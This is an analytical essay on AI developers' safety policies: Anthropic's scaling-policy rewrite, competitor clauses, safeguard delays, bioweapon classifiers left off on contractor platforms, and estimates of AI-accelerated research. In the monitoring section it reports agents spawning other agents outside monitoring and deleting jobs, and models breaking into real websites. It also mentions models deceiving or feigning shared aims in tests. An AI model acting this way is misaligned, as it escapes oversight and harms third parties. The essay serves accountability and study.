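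The February 2026 rewrite made the largest changes. Besides the pause, Anthropic removed the sequence of safety levels that had outlined safeguards for more than one stage ahead. It moved some of the most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to promote these recommendations but did not promise to follow them alone. Anthropic also dropped the separate threshold for entry-level research and the duty to make a case that the resulting risks were acceptable.

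Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, an officer responsible for the policy, anonymous channels for reporting violations, and a yearly outside check of whether it follows its main procedures. It added the Risk Reports and a public "roadmap" of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic said it would try not to weaken them merely because it could not achieve them. If a Risk Report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve it. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model that can greatly accelerate research and its public version omits important information.

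Anthropic also still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot. Both cases require Anthropic to judge what its rivals can do, and it admits it will often lack the information to do so. In the first case, it can avoid the delay by concluding that a rival is close behind.

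Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected to use thresholds to show other companies and governments that AI had become dangerous, but ambiguous test results made a weak case for asking others to act. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some higher safeguards also seemed to be more than any company could achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thought achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have defeated their purpose.

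Another reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is strongest when a close rival is less careful. It is weaker for a company with a clear lead, so the remaining promise to delay covers that case.

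### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published under his newsletter's name, thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that abandoning them makes future cooperation harder. He cites a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment from the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it was later tempted to act otherwise.

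Defenders reply that the commitment was never unconditional. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the escape clause mentioned competitors. Hubinger says he was explaining in 2023 where the lines were, not claiming they would never move. Karnofsky had expected major revisions from the beginning and never considered a voluntary pause a core goal. He now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had assumed. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.

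On the wording alone, the critics have the better case, because the escape clause is only a partial defence. The clause applied if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act. But when the company rewrote the policy, it said the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused while careless ones continued, had not yet arisen. It therefore dropped the promise without claiming the conditions for an exception had been met.

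That does not make the rewrite a mistake. Habryka wants Anthropic held accountable for abandoning the old policy, but he also considers that policy unworkable and thinks the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz prefers an open change to a quiet one just before a release. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred honesty about this to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added reporting.

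Mowshowitz's more practical objection is that the new policy requires nothing before a release. In his second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he adds that Anthropic no longer has to make sure it can pause, so it may be unprepared if it ever wants to. A Risk Report can appear months after a model is released, and even a candid one adds no safeguards.

He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The company has since slowed down in some ways. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it held back its Mythos model for four months. On 30 November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the main training run of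 its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive described the aim as slowing down enough to steer safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". Six weeks is about 0.4 doublings at the recent rate, and the effect on capability may be smaller because a company can improve its models in other ways meanwhile. These decisions support Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule, but they do not replace an if-then commitment. Outsiders could not have predicted from a published threshold when Anthropic would slow down, and they cannot tell when it will speed up again.

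### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added its own exception when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

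This clause is narrower than Anthropic's old one in one respect, because it requires a rival to have released a system, which outsiders can usually see. But OpenAI still judges whether that system is high-risk and lacks comparable safeguards. The company would gain by judging a rival's model dangerous and its own model safe. The same staff can therefore overestimate the risk of one model and underestimate the risk of the other, and both errors would weaken OpenAI's safeguards.

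The clause also makes commitments depend on the least careful developer. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and a rival scored 3, the clause would let a company at 8 drop to just above 3. Other companies with similar clauses could then do the same. OpenAI's check on overall risk could prevent this. But although ten weakly protected models together might be much more dangerous than one, each company could argue that adding one more makes little difference when several already exist.

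### Promises an earlier self would have made

If a company's present judgement is suspect, it could defer to a past one through retroactive if-then commitments. Developers would act as if they had written commitments several years ago and adopt the safeguards they would have promised then. For example, someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI models showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done both in tests, so on this view developers should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and those safeguards are in place.

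Strict rules were easier to write in 2020, when nobody had to cancel a product to write one or was trying to keep up with a rival's latest model. But people also knew less. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. If a developer had promised strong safeguards for such a program, the trigger would have fired in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which could do almost nothing except play chess, beat Garry Kasparov.

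Another weakness of an imagined promise is that the person imagining it knows what has happened since. They can choose a threshold that models have recently passed or one that models haven't, depending on whether they want a pause in 2026. Commitments that companies actually published are better evidence, because nobody can adjust them afterwards.

The evidence from Anthropic's published thresholds is mixed. In 2024 the company decided that a model able to copy itself and operate independently, at the level it had first considered, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. If it was right, keeping the 2023 threshold just to honor an earlier promise would have triggered unnecessary safeguards. The requirement for security against states is different. Karnofsky has said that he already doubted companies could achieve it if powerful AI arrived soon, but he expected them to object to anything unachievable.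 He had therefore recognized the difficulty before 2026, although ignoring it had more serious consequences as the threshold approached.

A company's earlier judgement is a better guide to how much risk is tolerable than to which test result indicates that risk. Tolerable risk is mostly a question of values, and a company may be more impartial about it before it has a product to sell. What a test result indicates is a factual question, so later evidence should count. Developers could still make some use of old thresholds without obeying them, by reporting whether each new model crosses them. For instance, Anthropic could have kept publishing its judgement on the entry-level researcher threshold, since concluding that a model had crossed it would no longer have triggered anything expensive.

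### Honest error or strategy

Feynman could not tell whether the shuttle managers believed their figure. He thought they might have been trying to reassure the government to secure funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's records for years, argued in 1996 that both engineers and managers had followed the rules and gradually come to see O-ring damage as normal. She found little evidence that they had knowingly endangered the crew.

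Whether a company hides a high risk estimate or sincerely arrives at a low one can matter in law. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that hides a high estimate could therefore be liable, while one that sincerely arrives at a low estimate may not be. Penalties can deter people from concealing an estimate they know is right, but not from believing a wrong one. People who believe a wrong estimate need independent estimates and feedback, as do banks that calculate their own risks.

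A company's private estimates would be the most direct evidence of whether its optimism was sincere. If its safety team put the chance of crossing a threshold at 40% and the company published 5%, it would have to explain the difference. If the team had also said 5% while outsiders with the same data said 40%, a sincere error would be more likely. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who could notice such a gap. The previous version gave that access to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed it to protect sensitive information, so fewer people can now compare the public version with the original.

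A motive can bias estimates that staff sincerely believe, and their private estimates would not reveal this. One check is to have the same staff assess unlabelled results from their own models and from rivals'. If they underestimate all the models equally, their tests are probably too weak, but if they underestimate only the ones they recognise as their own, a motive is probably biasing them. Records of repeated tests could also show whether staff questioned unwelcome results more often than welcome ones.

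A change in the consequences of declaring a threshold is also informative. Karnofsky expected that honesty would be easier in Risk Reports once a high estimate no longer meant a pause. Anthropic ruled out its entry-level research threshold two weeks before the rewrite, and nine months after the rewrite it said it might soon meet the more demanding one. The old rule may have discouraged candour, but the models had also improved, which could explain the change by itself. Repeating the Opus 4.6 assessment after the rewrite, with the same evidence and the old definition, would separate the two explanations.

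## Safeguards that take longer or work less well than planned

A company can declare on time that its model has reached a threshold and still leave the model unprotected, because the safeguards are unfinished or flawed. To avoid this, the company has to forecast how its own work will go, which people do badly even when they don't want to play down a risk.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", the habit of expecting a task to go smoothly despite knowing that similar tasks have usually run late. In the best-known test of it, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses, and how long the work would take if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

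| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

About 30% of the students finished by their predicted date. The average thesis took 64% longer than the average best guess and a week longer than the average worst case, so asking the students for a pessimistic date would not have been enough. A six-month safeguard project that also overran by 64% would take 9.8 months, and the safeguards in the faster worked example would be 7.7 months late instead of 3.9.

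Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, found the same optimism about everyday plans. In a telephone survey, 266 adults in Ontario named a household project or leisure activity that they hoped to complete within three months but had not begun. On average they gave themselves a 67% chance of finishing, but only 31% did. Shoppers leaving a hardware store with their supplies finished more often. They gave themselves a 92% chance of finishing within 30 days, and 75% did. Of the 87 shoppers who said they were certain to finish, 13 did not.

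The shoppers had already started and were looking only a month ahead. Safeguards that a company has not yet designed are more like the projects in the telephone survey.

To test whether people are over-optimistic because they forget what could go wrong, Poon and colleagues had some participants rate the likely obstacles and competing demands before making a prediction. Their predictions were no lower. People also judged the effect of obstacles fairly accurately. They expected it to be 5.8 out of 10 on average, and three months later they rated it at 6.0. Their mistake was to rely too much on how strongly they intended to do the work. In the telephone survey, people with stronger intentions were also more over-optimistic.

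One of the researchers describes a more direct test in The Conversation. Students predicted whether they would complete an online survey two weeks later. Those who heard that the researcher desperately needed them thought they were more likely to take part, but they were no more likely to do it. An email reminder on the day did raise participation, but students who knew they would get one had not expected it to make a difference.

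When people make a prediction, they already have their intentions in mind, while past cases take effort to recall and may not seem comparable. When Buehler and his colleagues had students think aloud, the students talked mostly about their plans and seldom about earlier assignments. They also tended to blame earlier delays on one-off causes, such as a computer failure, which made those delays seem irrelevant to the next task. In another experiment, each student was paired with an observer, and the observers did not underestimate how long the student's task would take. A safety team's determination to finish may therefore make its predicted dates less reliable, and adding a list of risks to the plan may not correct them.

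### Overruns in large projects

Organisations with professional planners also run late. In 2002 the Danish economist Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28%, and 45% for railways. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg later collected data on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, of which 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% met both and delivered the promised benefits.

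Most AI safeguards are computer systems, and Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 computing projects in 2011. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by about 200% and its schedule by almost 70%. The other five-sixths must have averaged about 8% under budget. A company whose last few safeguards arrived on time could easily have avoided a large overrun by luck.

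Flyvbjerg distinguishes two main causes. Planners may deceive themselves, as the students did, or they may deliberately understate costs to get the project approved. His 2002 paper favoured deliberate understatement, because honest errors should fall both above and below the true cost, and planners should have learned from them. This argument is not conclusive, because the planning fallacy also produces errors in one direction, and the students had not learned from their earlier assignments either.

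Overruns can occur even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a company is choosing between three safeguard designs that would take equally long to build, and its time estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20%. If it picks the design with the shortest estimate, that estimate will be about 17% too low on average. Some researchers, such as Peter Love, object that Flyvbjerg's figures depend on which early estimate he compares with the final cost, since projects often grow in scope after the estimate is made.

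An AI company may want to promise an early date for its safeguards, because saying they are on track can help it avoid a pause. It may also want to promise a later date that it is more likely to meet. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic says missing the goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap would "reflect poorly" on it.

### Security that nobody can yet build

In 2024 RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. The lowest protects against amateurs, the third against criminal groups and insiders, and the fourth against most operations by the leading state hackers. The fifth, which RAND considered not yet possible, has to withstand those hackers' highest-priority operations. A company that made this level the "then" part of its commitment would have no past cases to help it estimate how long the work would take.

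Anthropic's position in August 2026 was similar. Its current protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document. They do not cover states that can combine several unknown software flaws, and Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could stop such states. It also expected the task to get harder, because new data centres add places to attack and attackers may improve faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways to copy its models' abilities. If a security project takes twice as long as planned, the original design may no longer be enough when it is finished.

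In April 2026 Anthropic set out to build a small prototype of its main systems under extreme security. The first phase, an inventory of components and a preliminary estimate of costs, was due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that the staff could work on more general security improvements. This extended the phase from six weeks to six months. In the terms Poon and colleagues use, the cause was a competing demand rather than an obstacle in the work itself. Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it was more hopeful and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

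### Filters that were switched off

A safeguard can be ready on time and still fail to cover everything it should. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers that block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and chat with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 contractors had access to these platforms, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without checks that could keep out a would-be attacker.

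The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to alert them. For these users the safeguard was eleven months late, although the trigger had fired early.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people testing the defences. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and making a weapon would take sustained help.

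The company nevertheless raised its February 2026 rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". The February report had not covered the contractor platforms. The Next Web also quotes Anthropic as saying that the discovery meant "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

That is a sensible inference, because small chances of a gap add up. If there are 20 routes to a company's models, and each has an independent 98% chance of being properly covered, there is a 33% chance that at least one is not (1 − 0.98²⁰). Average coverage can also overstate how well a safeguard works. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests and runs on 95% of traffic would stop 94% of them if attackers chose their routes at random, but it would stop none from an attacker who knew about the gap and used it.

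Finding the mistake required checking whether the filter was on. Harder testing would not have revealed it, since such tests measure how well a filter works when it is on. An outside tip revealed the second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks with the powerful Mythos Preview model without biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route within a day of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks.

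### Monitoring

Companies also monitor their own use of AI to catch models that act against instructions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

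The review, published by METR, was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Outsiders cannot check the withheld examples. But if the reviewers are right about why the risk was low, their findings will be less reassuring as models improve, even if the monitoring stays as good as it is now.

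Two published cases also show safeguards working less well than planned. In one, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on sensitive computers, outside the automated monitoring, and the agent started other agents. Staff found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. In the other, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic noticed this only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The report still somewhat improved his opinion of the company, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad and had not expected it to disclose them.

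### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's roadmap lets readers compare some safety plans with their results. The company publishes its goals partly as a "forcing function" to make its departments work together. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. In another of Koehler's studies, students were more likely to reach their savings goals if they had to report their progress every two weeks. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* and its current roadmap.

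| Goal | First target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| First phase of the extreme-security prototype | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
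| Systematic checks of models against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October, partly achieved |
| Internal search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of all critical development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open |

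Of the seven goals Anthropic has closed, it finished five early or within about a week of their first target. That is far better than the telephone survey or Flyvbjerg's projects. But several of the goals were modest first steps, such as writing a report, and Anthropic judged the results itself. It counted the extreme-security prototype as broadly achieved although it had put little effort into the physical controls that were part of the original plan.

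The goal Anthropic met early was one of the harder ones. In February, it had warned that finding jailbreaks internally was a research problem on which "progress may be hard to predict". It tested its automated system with eight questions from its bug bounty programme on three generations of its biological classifiers, giving 24 comparisons with human submissions. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had lasted weeks to months.

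Several features of the goal probably made it easier to plan for. Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind, and success meant beating a set score. Researchers got a result every day or two, so they could learn quickly which ideas worked. One team could also do much of the work without changing how the rest of the company operated. Flyvbjerg gives a similar explanation for why the average cost overrun is about 1% for solar farms and about 120% for nuclear power stations. Solar builders repeat a small, standard job many times and learn as they go, while each nuclear station is a huge custom project.

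Faster AI progress may also have helped, because a better model can write better attacks. For most safeguards, it only brings the deadline closer.

The goal of checking models against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how they should behave, had no comparable score. Anthropic tested its arguments for the models' alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That could mean the data were sound or that the check was weak. It is hard to forecast when such a goal will be complete without defining what would count as completing it.

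One early finish is little evidence that Anthropic forecasts research well. If its "moderate confidence" meant a 70% chance, the work should finish early about 70% of the time, so the date was later than its best guess. Beating the bounty hunters is also weak evidence of how the system compares with an attacker who has a state's resources. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, and even the institute may be far from the best possible. Anthropic still has to fix the problems its system finds.

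A safeguard's calendar deadline may also fall after the arrival of the capability it is meant for. Anthropic planned to finish four sets of safeguards by the time its models reached the threshold for automated research: the ambitious security projects, the monitoring of all critical development, the alignment checks and the internal search for jailbreaks. None was complete on 15 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the jailbreak search was finished at least 83 days after the models reached the threshold, even though it was 87 days ahead of its published target. The company-wide security improvements, which were not among the four sets, have a target of July 2027, but Anthropic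 thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

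## Two thresholds in practice: help with biological weapons and AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has acted on two of its thresholds without being sure that any model had crossed them. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Uncertainty at first kept it from acting on its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In August 2026 the company privately estimated that it was just short of this threshold and might already have passed it, but said publicly that it had not been met. It declared the threshold met in November.

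### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had about three months' warning in the biological case. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that its next model might well need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. A few weeks earlier, it had published a prototype of the most important safeguard, classifiers that screen for dangerous content.

One of the main tests of the next model, Claude Opus 4, was a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the plans an average of 25% in the internet-only group, 42% in the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% in the group with Opus 4.

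Opus 4 users therefore scored 2.5 times as high as people without a model. But each group had only about ten people, and the margin of error was 13 points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. Within those margins, the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12). Anthropic considered the result too low to show a clear danger but too high to dismiss.

Its other tests were also inconclusive. Opus 4 did better than earlier models in some areas of biology knowledge and in using specialised tools, but its results on weapons-specific knowledge were mixed. Writing a good plan is also much easier than carrying it out, and the later laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices.

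The policy in force at the time put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released the model with the safeguards switched on and said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It did rule out the next level for Opus 4, and it released Sonnet 4 the same day under the older, weaker standard.

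The new safeguards covered both misuse and theft. Classifiers checked users' questions and the model's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access and a limit on how fast data could leave its network. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would slow down a thief copying them and give staff a better chance of noticing.

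Anthropic's tests of the prototype suggest that a false alarm would have been a real burden for a company short of chips, but a small one compared with pausing development. On an older model, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for users' ordinary requests by about 0.4 percentage points and the amount of computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

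For most outside users, the safeguards were in place when the model was released. The main exception was the contractor platforms, where a wrong setting kept the classifiers off for eleven months.

### Similar decisions at other companies

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" capability as a precaution. It added a classifier to flag conversations about biology and a second model to check whether the answers are dangerous. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model in August.

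That month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is below the critical level. xAI described filters for biological and chemical weapons in its documentation for Grok 4.

These decisions are weaker evidence of danger than four independent findings would be. Several of the companies used the same test of practical virology, so a flaw in it would have affected all of their results. Each company also knew what the earlier ones had done. Once Anthropic had released a model with bioweapons filters and kept its customers, its rivals had less reason to fear that such filters would put them at a disadvantage.

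### What counts as doubling

The research threshold concerns the speed of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it under Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second applies when Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI capabilities advancing at double the normal rate.

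For the second route, Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling progress in this sense takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra explains that capability grows through both more training compute and better methods, and that AI assistance mainly speeds up improvements in methods. If each normally contributes half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

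Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work alone does not speed up discoveries proportionally. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling that rate then takes nine times as much labour. The table applies this simple model, with methods contributing half of normal growth.

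| Researchers work | Methods improve | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 12 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

Keeping up the faster pace takes even more labour, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra arrived at a rough figure of tenfold for October 2026 this way.

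This makes common measures of productivity hard to compare with the threshold. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling output would raise total progress by only about a fifth in Cotra's model.

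A fourfold productivity gain would raise it by half. Anthropic had reported a gain of this size from its Mythos model, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what this claim would mean. On one reading, Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

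### The February survey

In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. In the survey Anthropic described when it released the model, none of 16 employees thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

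A sample of 16 can miss a minority view. If 17% of all the company's researchers had thought such a replacement possible, there would still have been a 5% chance that the sample included none of them (0.83¹⁶). A larger sample would not have helped if the staff all misjudged the model in the same way.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence for the argument was inadequate. METR criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which it was expected to correct.

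METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself. A survey about replacing researchers would not detect this, because every employee could truthfully answer "no" while the company's rate of progress doubled.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Such reports are a lagging indicator, because they would appear only after the automation had happened. METR advised Anthropic to run larger surveys with more detailed answers and to report evidence that could give earlier warning.

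### "Less than a factor of 2"

The evidence was closer to the threshold by the time of Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering its models up to 15 July. The company wrote that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", so the threshold had not been met. According to SiliconANGLE, it added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, was that the company's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

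The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but thought its models had played a key part in sustaining the faster pace. Anthropic had made a similar claim about its Mythos Preview model earlier in 2026. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

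Outsiders also could not try the strongest model behind the August estimate. Anthropic did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal system that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

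The public statement was literally true. But if capability normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a pace 1.97 times as fast gives 76-fold growth and a doubled pace gives 81-fold. That difference has no practical importance and is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Readers of the public version could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its review, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. One would expect this from a central estimate slightly below the threshold.

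### METR's own estimate

METR also separately assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

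The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the AECI results. The table lists them with the other estimates, which do not all use the same baseline.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 | Not given |
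| One indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | Not given |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same analysis under other assumptions | Not given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 | Not given |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | About 1.3 to 3 |

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include or assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. METR found that most of the other assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to what the index can show. Even on the narrower interval, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2.

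METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warned that progress on clearly specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

Adding the latest unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for a recent Haiku model, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models could explain the data as a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the trend. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible. METR dated each model from the day most of the company's employees could use it. An outsider who dates progress by public releases will notice an acceleration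 later.

### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

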